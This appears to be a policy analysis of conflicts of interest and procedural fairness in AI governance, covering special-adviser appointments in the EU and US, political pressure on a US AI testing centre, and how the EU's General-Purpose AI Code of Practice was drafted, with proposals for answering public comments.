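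The Commission does not regard the Siemens post as a conflict of interest. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Bertuzzi that the Commission fully supported the AI Act and that Snabe "is there for the other side", meaning innovation. This is a poor defence of Snabe as an independent adviser, because it describes him as a representative. If the Commission wanted a representative, it could have said so, but it would then have had to explain why one company's chairman should speak for all of European industry.

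The Commission could more plausibly argue that Snabe only gives advice, and that everyone who receives it knows about Siemens. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU's AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* that in September he told commissioners to concentrate on using AI to raise productivity instead of chasing American and Chinese models. Someone with no stake could easily give the same advice, but it would also suit companies that sell AI to factories, including Siemens. The commissioners can allow for that when the advice is this general, but they will find it harder when his report recommends a particular exemption or subsidy and they lack the knowledge to check it.

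### The rules on special advisers

Snabe is legally a "special adviser", a status the Commission uses to bring in outsiders for a limited time. Its 2007 rules require the commissioner who appoints a special adviser to ensure that the adviser's outside activities do not conflict with the new duties. Article 11 of the Staff Regulations, the EU's employment law for its officials, also applies to special advisers. It forbids them to deal with any matter in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence.

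In a 2017 decision, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, described how the Commission applies these rules. The commissioner's private office sends the human resources department the candidate's sworn statement that there is no conflict. The department checks the file, and the commissioners decide together.

The process starts with two people who want the appointment to happen, the candidate and the commissioner who chose him. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2017), whose complaint prompted the inquiry, the Ombudsman told the Commission to "establish its own view" of conflicts rather than rely on an adviser's judgement. She also wanted commissioners' offices to wait for the human resources department's conclusions before signing their own assurance that there was no conflict. The Commission replied that it assessed conflicts from the start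 of the procedure, and that the offices normally knew enough about a candidate before his form arrived. That may be true, but an office that has already picked its candidate has little reason to look for objections.

Earlier cases show how differently the Commission has handled outside posts:

- Rolf Linkohr advised the energy commissioner while sitting on the boards of two energy companies. European Sources Online's *Commissioners’ advisers come out of the shadows* reports that the Commission ended his contract because he had not provided an assurance about conflicts by the deadline. He therefore lost the post over a missing document, and the Commission did not have to decide whether the board seats were acceptable.
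- Pat Cox advised the consumer commissioner and had outside business interests. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that there was no conflict because he advised on how to communicate consumer policy, not on what it should be.
- Edmund Stoiber, a former prime minister of Bavaria, led a team that sought to cut the cost of EU regulation. The Ombudsman found maladministration because the Commission had bypassed the conflict checks, according to the BBC's *EU Commission criticised over special adviser appointment*.

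The Commission could not easily reuse the argument it used in the Cox case for Snabe, whose mandate includes advising on how innovation fits with EU legislation. The Stoiber finding does not settle his case either, because the Commission says it did carry out an assessment. Outsiders cannot judge whether that assessment was any good without reading it. In the Cox case, the Commission published advisers' CVs and sworn statements but withheld the declarations of their activities, citing data protection.

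There are also few rules for the period after an adviser leaves. A Commission spokesman promised "specific safeguards" for Snabe's possible return to industry but gave no details (Agence Europe, *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place*, 2026). The European Commission's (2018) decision on its staff's outside activities and later jobs expressly excludes special advisers. Article 16 of the Staff Regulations imposes a general duty of integrity with no end date, and the European Ombudsman has recorded the Commission's view that this duty bars former staff from working on their old cases. That works for a competition official who leaves with a list of cases, but someone who has advised on a whole industry has no such list. Snabe also cannot have a cooling-off period before working for Siemens, because he never stopped working for the company.

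By September, the Commission had not answered the campaigners' letter. On 10 September the Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to reply, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). The inquiry now also covers the appointment itself. The European Ombudsman's case page, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), updated on 12 November, lists possible failures to deal with conflicts of interest and to be transparent. The Ombudsman has not announced a finding. She cannot cancel the appointment, and Snabe may have delivered his report before she reaches a conclusion.

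### David Sacks and the two waivers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in early 2025 while continuing to work at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He could do both because he was a "special government employee", a category meant for outside experts who help the government temporarily. The White House openly acknowledged that he had financial interests in the subjects he advised on and allowed him to work on them anyway.

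Special government employees may work up to 130 days in any 365, about half of a normal working year. Senator Warren's office (2025) explains that any day with more than trivial work counts towards the limit, and that private employers may pay these employees for time they spend on government work. The looser rules make sense for a scientist who attends four meetings a year, but less so for Sacks, the president's main adviser on AI. In September 2025, Warren asked whether he had stayed within the limit.

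A federal criminal law forbids government employees to take part in matters that affect their own finances. The official who appointed an employee can waive the ban after deciding that the employee's financial interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. Sacks received two of these waivers in March 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI.

By then, David Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency, of which at least $85 million belonged to Sacks (Weiss, 2025, *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*). He also sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Public's Radio's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*. He and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with links to AI.

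The White House reasoned that he had sold, or was selling, most of his AI and cryptocurrency assets, and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work, according to the New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). Whether a holding is substantial depends on what officials compare it with. An adviser worth $500 million who has 2% of his wealth in AI start-ups owns $10 million of them. That is a small share of his fortune but a lot of money, and a start-up can become worth many times more if the rules favor it.

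The total also depends on which companies count as AI companies. The investigation found that Sacks's filings listed most of the investments in question as software or hardware, though the companies promoted themselves as AI businesses. Nobody outside government could check the figures when the first waiver appeared, because Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public, which senators complained about in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee.

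The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the central sentence of the cryptocurrency waiver, which White House counsel David Warrington signed. The waiver covers "particular matters of general applicability", which means rules for a whole industry rather than a contract or investigation that concerns one company. The distinction works well for an official with a few shares, who gains little from a rule that affects thousands of firms. But an investor with stakes in hundreds of companies gains from almost any rule that helps their industry, and may gain more from such rules than from any single contract.

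Sacks rejected the criticism, writing on X that the New York Times had strung together anecdotes that did not support its headline. His spokeswoman said he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money. That loss is plausible, since he gave up assets that could have risen in value, but his critics were mainly worried about the assets he kept. Kathleen Clark, a law professor who specialises in government ethics, criticised the quality of the waivers.

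Who grants a waiver also matters. Warrington worked for Trump, who wanted Sacks in the job and had fired the head of the Office of Government Ethics a month earlier. To build trust in its waivers, a government could require the agreement of an ethics officer whom the president cannot easily dismiss.

Sacks left earlier in 2026 for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Trump has since commissioned that council to write a report on AI risks. Cooling-off rules would not have covered Sacks' move from one advisory post to another, because they apply to people who leave government.

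### Selling first: Ian Hogarth

Britain relied more on the sale of conflicting investments. In June 2023 the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had put money into Anthropic, to chair the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (the large models behind systems such as chatbots) or tools to make those models safer. This suited the job because the taskforce would test those companies' models. He kept his partnership in Plural, a venture capital firm that backs European start-ups, so he still had some interest in the technology industry's success. That interest was much less likely to affect his judgement of a particular model than shares in its developer would have been.

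### Pressure from inside the government

All these tools guard against an official's private interests, but the danger can also come from the official's superiors. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it.

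Other reporting makes the account more credible. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director. By late November, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was due to run the cyber office temporarily (DiMolfetta, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, 2026). If the officials still reported to that office, the people testing AI models would answer partly to the head of US intelligence.

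Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress the center's findings to please technology companies. Others told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The second view deserves some weight, because the center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. But CAISI had already stopped publishing its evaluations, and Congress began asking why in August. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the center's ability to share findings with the public was in doubt. Unless the center publishes its findings, nobody outside government can tell whether they were changed before they reached the president.

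A conflict-of-interest form would not reveal any of this. A tester with no shares, outside job or relatives in the industry could pass every check and still tone down a report because her superior wanted her to, and she cannot recuse herself from her own superior. An elected government is entitled to set the center's priorities, for example by asking it to test for biological risks before cyber risks, but it should not be able to change the results. A fixed term for the director, dismissal only for stated reasons and a deadline for publishing each evaluation would protect the results and leave the government in control of priorities.

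CAISI's directors have had no such protection. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center, but replaced him within days. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that a department official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. But MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

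Burns's recent job at Anthropic was a fair reason to ask whether he still had shares in the company, and to keep him away from tests of its models for a while. If the Post is right, though, the White House treated his past job more severely than it had treated Sacks's current investments. Officials with that much discretion can use a conflict of interest as an excuse to remove someone they dislike for other reasons. Written criteria that apply to every candidate would make this harder.

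### Would anything be left of the job?

Before choosing someone, an appointing official can list the main parts of the job, write the candidate's remaining interests next to each one, and cross out the parts from which the candidate would have to step aside. The table does this for Snabe, using the mandate in the Commission's announcement and the interests in the campaigners' letter.

| Part of Snabe's mandate | Interests that bear on it |
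|---|---|
| Data centres | Bloom Energy board seat and securities |
| High-performance computing and chips | Temasek's stake in Nvidia |
| Language models and cloud services | Suspended Google Cloud seat; Temasek's stakes in Amazon and Alibaba |
| Advanced AI software | C3.ai shares |
| Use of AI across industry | Siemens chairmanship |
| Fit between innovation and EU law | Siemens chairmanship, given the company's lobbying on the AI Act |

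If Snabe stepped aside wherever he had an interest, he would have no work left. Some of these interests are less serious than others. Temasek, for example, owns so many companies that a director has little reason to favour one of them. Snabe could remove most of the conflicts in the first four rows by selling his shares and leaving every board except Siemens'. But the last two rows cover the core of a job in industrial AI, and he could remove those conflicts only by leaving Siemens. If he was unwilling to leave, the Commission could still have asked him to give evidence as Siemens' chairman while somebody else wrote the report.

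Sacks would have failed the same check because his job was to advise on policy for industries in which he had hundreds of investments, which is also why he needed such broad waivers. When a candidate needs a waiver for most of the job, the official should probably look for another candidate. Hogarth would have passed after selling his shares in model developers.

Most candidates will fall somewhere in between. Suppose a health ministry wants an adviser on AI for 80 days, and the best candidate consults for a company that makes software for reading scans. A colleague can cover the work on scans if it would take up eight of those days, but if it would take up 50, the ministry needs someone else. The official should also consider what the work involves, because even eight days could include the one decision for which the ministry wanted an adviser. Publishing the completed list with the appointment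 would let outsiders see what the adviser will not work on. The 41 members of the European Parliament had to ask the Commission for much of this information about Snabe.

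## Running a drafting process with a thousand participants

The EU's Code of Practice is probably the most ambitious attempt so far to write AI rules with companies, campaigners and academics commenting on each draft. The AI Office, which organised the work between July 2024 and July 2025, had to decide who could join, who would write the text, how long the comment periods would last, and whether anyone should get extra meetings with the drafters. It gave extra meetings to the companies whose models the Code covers, and many of the campaigners' complaints are about that choice.

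### Why the EU chose a code

Lawmakers added general-purpose models to the AI Act late in the negotiations and left their providers' duties rather vague. For example, a provider of a very capable model must assess and reduce "systemic risks", but the Act gives little detail on how. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, formal standards would have taken too long because the duties applied from August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force.

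The Commission could also have written detailed rules itself, and the Act lets it do so if a code proves inadequate. But its officials would then have had less help from people who run safety tests in working out what a competent test looks like.

### Who could join

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) was open from 30 July to 25 August, 26 days during the summer holidays. Model providers and other companies needed existing or planned operations in the EU. Academics and expert organisations could apply from anywhere. Civil society and rightsholders' groups needed a presence in the EU and had to show that they represented a wider group, so a novelist, for example, had to apply through a writers' association.

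The AI Office reasoned that the Code would not affect a campaign group outside the EU. That is debatable, since a provider will probably not run separate safety tests for Europe and Kenya. The rule was also more lenient toward companies, which could join based on plans alone.

Organisations had to be listed in the EU's Transparency Register. Academics took part as individuals, and only those who wanted to chair a working group had to declare their interests. As with the Advisory Forum, an academic's grant from a developer could therefore go unnoticed.

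Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. They included people from almost 400 approved organisations, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published in April 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl. The AI Office divided this plenary into four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess the risks of the most capable models, how to reduce those risks technically, and how companies should manage them internally.

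Participants could join as many groups as they liked, which again favoured organisations with more staff. A single discussion for everyone would have been worse, since a copyright lawyer has little to add to a debate about securing a model against theft.

### Thirteen unpaid authors

The AI Office appointed five independent chairs and eight independent vice-chairs to write the text, so every participant had to persuade the same 13 people. Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN AI Panel, led the group on technical measures. If the AI Office had instead asked the providers for a draft and negotiated changes, the discussion would have started from what the providers wanted.

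Candidates needed expertise, experience of running a complicated process, and independence. The AI Office required them to have no financial or other interest "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". It later used the same ambiguous phrase in the rules for the EU Scientific Panel. Candidates had to declare any direct or indirect interest related to the Code. But the AI Office said only that it "might" publish the declarations of those it appointed, which is a weak commitment given how much control they had over the Code's wording.

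Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) write in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the AI Office chose them partly for their "absence of financial interests". That wording is stricter than the original requirement, which excluded only interests that could affect their independence, but it doesn't cover opinions or employers. Some of the chairs had well-known views on the dangers of advanced AI, and a drafter who wanted a balance of views would have had to look for it across the whole group.

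The chairs and vice-chairs were unpaid, although the AI Office expected them to work every week from September to April, with some intensive periods. People can accept such terms only if a university, think tank or other employer supports them, so the employer's donors may have an indirect interest in the work. Paying 13 people €400 a day for 60 days would have cost €312,000. The Commission pays the members of its Scientific Panel, and the case for paying the Code's drafters was at least as strong.

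### Three drafts in four months

The industry complained early about the speed. *AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, an article on the Disruptive Competition Project, a blog run by the technology trade association CCIA, calls the timetable unprecedented for such an ambitious exercise. The table shows how long participants had to comment in writing.

| Text | Published | Comments closed | Time to comment | Responses |
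|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire before drafting | 30 July 2024 | September 2024 | Several weeks | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | November 2024 | 10 days, by CCIA's count | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 days | – |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | – | None | – |

The AI Office had promised two weeks for each draft. CCIA may have counted working days, in which case its ten days equal two weeks.

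The 27 days for the December draft included the holidays. A charity whose office closed from 21 December to 5 January had ten working days left, and one person might have had to read 21 commitments and consult the charity's members in that time. A company with a large policy team could divide the work or ask someone to work through the break. CCIA Europe, the association's Brussels office, published a statement criticising the December draft on the day it appeared.

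The order of events in January made this worse. The European Commission's web page on the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists the working group meetings in the week of 13 January and separate workshops for providers in the week of 20 January. Written comments were due on 15 January, so some participants may have heard the chairs explain the draft only after the deadline. Providers met the chairs after everyone else's comments were in.

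Small organisations also had trouble planning. The March draft came nearly a month late, and participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that it arrived without warning. Sometimes they had to apply to speak about a document before receiving it. The European Writers' Council complained privately to Commissioner Virkkunen about a "rushed procedure".

The authors were short of time too, with about three weeks between the comments on the November draft and the publication of the December draft. Reading 354 responses at half an hour each takes 177 hours, or more than four working weeks. Oliver and colleagues acknowledged that they had concentrated on clarifying and adding details, and that some passages were unchanged only because they had not got to them yet. Participants whose suggestions were missing from the December draft could not tell whether the authors had rejected them or not yet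 considered them.

Much of the hurry came from the legal deadline of 2 May 2025, which the AI Office missed by ten weeks. Between the end of comments on the March draft and the publication of the final text, 102 days passed without another round of comments open to all participants. The AI Office could have published a fourth draft in May, allowed two weeks for comments, and still finished before August. Setting the comment deadline for each working group's chapter in a different week would have helped organisations with one policy officer without disadvantaging the others.

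### Who could do what

Everyone in the plenary could comment in writing and attend working group meetings. Providers could also meet the chairs and vice-chairs in workshops at every stage. The AI Office announced this at the start, explaining that the Code was mainly addressed to providers.

The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before a draft existed. The policy executive interviewed by Wei and colleagues observed that outsiders often have the most influence at this stage. The European Commission held the workshop under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The Commission promised to send high-level minutes to all plenary participants and to share the first draft with everyone at the same time.

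| | Model providers | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Written comments on drafts | Yes | Yes |
| Working group meetings | Yes | Yes, mainly by submitting questions beforehand |
| Workshops with the chairs | At every stage | One for civil society, after the March draft |
| Final text before publication | Most reportedly received it | No open round of comments |

The working group meetings gave most participants little chance to speak. People without a speaking slot could not unmute themselves, and there was no chat. Participants could submit questions through Slido, an online platform, and vote for others' questions. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular questions, and its sources say the office sometimes avoided controversial ones.

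Voting on questions is quick, but it favours the largest group. Suppose 60 participants want to discuss cybersecurity and 50 want to discuss discrimination. If each side votes for its own ten questions, the cybersecurity questions take all ten places. Reserving two questions for each type of participant would prevent this.

Small groups also had trouble finding allies. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked people up afterwards.

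### The dispute over access

In *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that large technology companies had structural advantages from early on and used them to weaken the Code. They say that 15 US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of a reported list of providers invited to the workshops. The other 350 or so organisations had no access to these meetings. Sources also said the AI Office never distributed the promised minutes.

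A civil society workshop took place only after the March draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said officials told attendees that only minor changes were still possible.

The investigators, who campaign against corporate lobbying, relied on interviews with insiders, some anonymous, and on confidential lobbying papers. None of the people they name was a chair or worked for a provider, and most belonged to organisations that wanted stricter rules. The investigators finished before the final text appeared, and the Commission did not answer their questions before publication.

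Some parts of their account are more reliable than others. The provider workshops certainly existed, since the AI Office itself announced them. The claim about missing minutes rests on the investigators' sources, though the Commission could easily refute it by giving the date it sent the minutes out. The conclusion that access changed the text is the hardest to establish.

A Commission spokesman later denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to take part through "the same channels", as Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The second claim cannot be right, because providers had the workshops as well as every channel open to the others. A better defence would have been that providers needed extra meetings and that the AI Office had been open about holding them.

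An article on CCIA's blog says that providers made up only 4% of participants, although they know the technology best and have to apply the Code. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. *EU’s GPAI Code* (2024), from CCIA Europe, adds that the December draft would endanger trade secrets and model security.

The 4% figure would matter more if participants had voted on the text. But the chairs decided what to write, so 40 providers with good arguments could prevail over the other 960 participants. The argument about secrets is better, because an engineer cannot explain in front of her competitors how her company protects a model from theft, and a chair who has never heard the explanation may write a measure that is useless or dangerous.

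But only some of what providers discussed needed to be secret. A company has reason to keep its security arrangements private, but no comparable reason to hide a request to delete a commitment. The AI Office could have kept technical details confidential and published each request for a change to the text within a few days, while comments were still open. It could also have held a workshop for civil society and another for rightsholders in each round. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the actual arrangement a possible compromise, since the AI Act had not required the AI Office to include civil society.

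### Discrimination in the December and March drafts

The clearest example in the campaigners' investigation concerns large-scale illegal discrimination. The December draft classed it as a "systemic risk", which providers had to assess and reduce. Microsoft and Google asked in identical wording for it to become optional, and the March draft moved it to "additional risks", which providers only had to consider.

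The companies got what they wanted, but not necessarily because of the workshops. The identical wording comes from papers that Microsoft and Google sent to national governments, whose representatives met the chairs separately through a subgroup of the AI Board in the week of 20 January. If lobbying caused the change, it could have worked through those governments as easily as through the workshops, and closing the workshops to providers would not have prevented it.

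The political mood had also changed. At the AI summit in Paris in February, Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The chairs were independent, but the AI Office gave them organisational support and legal advice, and they knew the Commission would have to judge whether their text was adequate.

They may also have had a legal reason. The AI Office's call for participants describes systemic risks as risks specific to the abilities of the most capable models. Simple hiring software can discriminate too, so a strict reader could conclude that discrimination does not belong on the list. But the same description mentions foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, which supports the opposite conclusion. Both readings were possible in December, and the chairs could have published a short explanation telling participants why they preferred one in March.

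Under the March draft, a provider had to check for discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's advanced capabilities. Van der Geest objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. The limit was a loss for the groups that had wanted a mandatory check, whoever was responsible for it.

### Measures that changed in different ways

Outside testing is a useful comparison because the industry opposed it just as firmly. CCIA complained that the November draft would require third parties to assess models, a duty lawmakers had rejected when negotiating the Act. The chairs kept a commitment on external risk assessment in December. The final Code still provides for outside evaluators, since the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) describes an AI Office workshop, planned for July 2026, on how independent and qualified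 they must be.

Providers therefore did not get everything they asked for, but they probably had more freedom in choosing an independent evaluator because the definition of that term was left until a year after publication.

The copyright provisions changed for both training data and model output. The November and December drafts called for a provider to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets it obtained from others. By March, it had to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them. A ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright likewise became a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

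Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories must respect paywalls when they collect data and keep their web crawlers away from known piracy sites. CCIA Europe thought the final provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs were worse than before. Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on copyright and fundamental rights, while providers had obtained "important concessions".

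The chairs also dropped their key performance indicators, which would have measured whether a company was keeping each commitment. The December draft included example indicators and asked for comments on them. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) removed them all, told participants not to expect any in the final version, and said that the chairs had sharpened the reporting duties instead. Commitments without indicators are easier to sign and harder to enforce, but clumsy indicators can push companies to improve a number instead of a model's safety. It is not clear who asked for the change.

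The last changes before publication are the strongest reason to suspect that access mattered. Benifei and four other members of the European Parliament complained that the Commission had allowed late changes that removed parts on public transparency and weakened the rules on assessing and reducing risks. They said the Parliament had not been consulted, while most providers had "reportedly" received the full text of the final draft.

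Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) had made a similar allegation ten days before the code's publication, writing in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had held bilateral meetings with the Commission and had exclusive access to the latest version. Paul Nemitz is a former director at the Commission and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, a think tank on AI governance. Neither they nor the members of parliament gave documentary evidence, and both groups may have relied on the same sources.

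If the reports are correct, the AI Office abandoned the equal access to drafts it had started with, and providers could object to wording that no other participant could defend. But officials may have been responding not only to companies but also to the US government, which sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code in April 2025. That letter came too late to explain the March draft's treatment of discrimination.

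### The threat not to sign

Companies can refuse to sign a voluntary code, which gives them power they lack when a government writes a binding rule. Meta's chief lobbyist said in early 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some officials had come to measure the Code's success by how many large companies signed, which made refusal an effective threat.

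Campaigners could not make the same threat. A charity that walks out loses its influence over the text, but its exit does not make the text look like a failure the way a large provider's does. Reporters Without Borders left, and other groups considered leaving. One representative told the investigators that staying meant helping to "rubber stamp" the result, but that the minimum requirements might fall further if they left.

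The threat not to sign the Code should have been weaker than it seemed, because a company that refuses must still comply with the AI Act and show that it does so in some other way, which will usually take more work. The Commission can also give a code general validity throughout the EU, or write common rules if it finds the code inadequate. Nemitz and Oueslati predict that US judges will award punitive damages against companies that do not sign, but this prediction is speculative and a poor basis for negotiation.

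Anyone running a similar process should prepare the rules for providers that don't sign the code before the talks begin. Suppose a provider expects to spend €1 million a year on complying with the code and €3 million on proving compliance without it. It will probably sign even if the drafters add a measure costing €500,000. If nobody knows what providers that don't sign will have to do, the provider can plausibly claim that not signing would be cheaper, and the drafters have no good way to check.

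### The consultants who supported the process

Thirteen unpaid people could not manage a thousand participants alone, so the AI Office hired a consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. The office had described such work in its call for participants as logistical and administrative, including "consolidating inputs". People who dealt with the consortium told Corporate Europe Observatory that it also reviewed or summarised written comments.

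Summarising comments is more sensitive than booking meetings. A chair who has no time to read 354 responses depends on what the summary includes. A contractor could bias the summary without inventing anything, for example by giving one company's objection a paragraph and 20 charities' objections a single line.

All three organisations had links to model providers. In 2023 Microsoft selected Wavestone to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave it a partner award in late 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the Code. Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, whose annual fees of €15,000 to €30,000 each would total €75,000 to €150,000.

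According to earlier reporting, Wavestone had no providers of general-purpose models among its clients. That may be true in a narrow sense, because most of the income from installing Copilot could come from the French companies that use it. But Wavestone still gains when products like Copilot sell well, and strict rules could delay them or make them more expensive. A form that covers only clients would miss this kind of interest.

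EU financial rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its ability to do the work impartially. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest policies for the European Parliament, said that ties to technology companies are not automatically a conflict of interest. He wanted to know whether the consortium had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy. The other two did not reply.

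By June 2025 the campaigners had complained to the European Ombudsman about Wavestone and Intellera, as Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The complaint relied partly on the Commission's own tender documents, which ruled out conflicting interests that might harm the performance of the contract.

There was a precedent in 2020, when the Commission paid the asset manager BlackRock to study how bank supervisors should take account of environmental and social factors. The Ombudsman at the time concluded that the Commission should have been "more vigilant" in checking for conflicts before awarding the contract, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*.

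The complaint about the consultants has no published outcome. In spring 2026, the current Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, described her three open inquiries into AI, and the complaint was not among them, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. She may have closed the case or never opened an inquiry. The campaigners have shown that the contractors had commercial ties that the Commission should have examined, but not that anyone distorted a summary.

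The AI Office could have published every response, with trade secrets removed, beside the contractor's summary, so that participants could check how the contractor had treated their comments. It could also have had its own staff write the summaries and left the consultants to run the meetings and mailing lists.

### Who signed and who can correct the text

By 30 July 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had committed to signing the Code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a page on a participant's website. Amazon also signed. Meta, which had objected most loudly, refused despite the concessions in the March draft and the final text. Nobody can know whether the other companies would have signed a stricter version.

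A signed code can still contain mistakes. One member of the European Parliament noticed that the AI Act requires providers to keep information about their models' energy use, while the Code seemed to exempt them in some circumstances. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission replied that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it.

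Ombudswoman Anjinho opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual parts. When she closed it in October, she encouraged the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

The Commission's position makes some sense, because letting officials rewrite any sentence after publication would undermine the authors' independence and the signatories' agreement. But it leaves no simple way to fix a single error. The March draft let the AI Office encourage updates, but signatories would have to sign them, so a company that benefited from an error could keep its advantage by declining to sign the correction. A better arrangement would keep the chairs in office for six months after publication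 and let them correct conflicts with the law after a short comment period open to everyone.

### The code on marking AI-generated content

The AI Office used much the same procedure for its next code, on how to mark AI-generated content and label deepfakes. The European Commission (2025) planned about ten months of drafting from October 2025, with two working groups instead of four. It again appointed chairs and vice-chairs to write the text after a public consultation. The chairs and vice-chairs had to be independent experts or academics, and participants were again unpaid, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Seeks Stakeholders for Code of Practice*.

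The timing of the consultation improved. It opened on 4 September, after the summer holidays, and the AI Office extended the application deadline from 2 October to 9 October. Halving the number of working groups should also have made the process easier to follow for an organisation with one policy officer.

The subject brought in a new kind of interested party when the AI Office invited developers of transparency techniques such as watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify AI-generated images or text. A company that sells one of these techniques knows which methods survive when someone crops or compresses an image. It also stands to gain many customers if the code recommends its method, so the chairs should ask someone else to test its product first.

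## Answering the input and checking the result for balance

People who commented on the Code of Practice often could not tell whether the chairs had rejected a suggestion or had not yet considered it. A written answer to each suggestion solves that problem. It also gives outsiders the records they need to check whether one group's suggestions were accepted more often than others', so a designer should plan the answers and the check together.

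### A feedback channel in seven steps

Suppose a draft rule gives AI developers five days to report a serious incident, and an association of small software firms asks for 15 days.

1. An official enters the request in a log, with the date, the organisation, the clause and the exact change it wants. Requests from meetings and phone calls go into the same log.
2. The government publishes the log and the comments, minus trade secrets and home addresses, while the comment period is still open. A patients' group can then reply that 15 days is too long for a fault in medical software.
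3. Staff group the requests that ask for the same change and list everyone behind them, so that 40 similar letters get one answer.
4. The drafters accept the request, accept part of it or reject it. Here they settle on ten days.
5. They give a reason that deals with the argument. "We took all views into account" would tell the association nothing. A useful answer would explain that small firms had shown they need a week to trace a fault, but that a 15-day limit would leave other users at risk for too long.
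6. Any drafter who disagrees adds a few lines of dissent.
7. For two weeks afterwards, anyone can ask an official who did not work on the draft to look again. That official considers only misread requests, factual mistakes and conflicts with the law, which stops the losing side from reopening every argument.

A draft that attracts 350 responses with five requests each produces 1,750 requests. If grouping reduces these to 500 and each takes half an hour to answer, the work takes 250 hours, which is nearly seven weeks for one person or less than two weeks for four. A government can do this for an important rule, but only if it allows for the time when it sets the deadline.

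### Individual answers and summary reports

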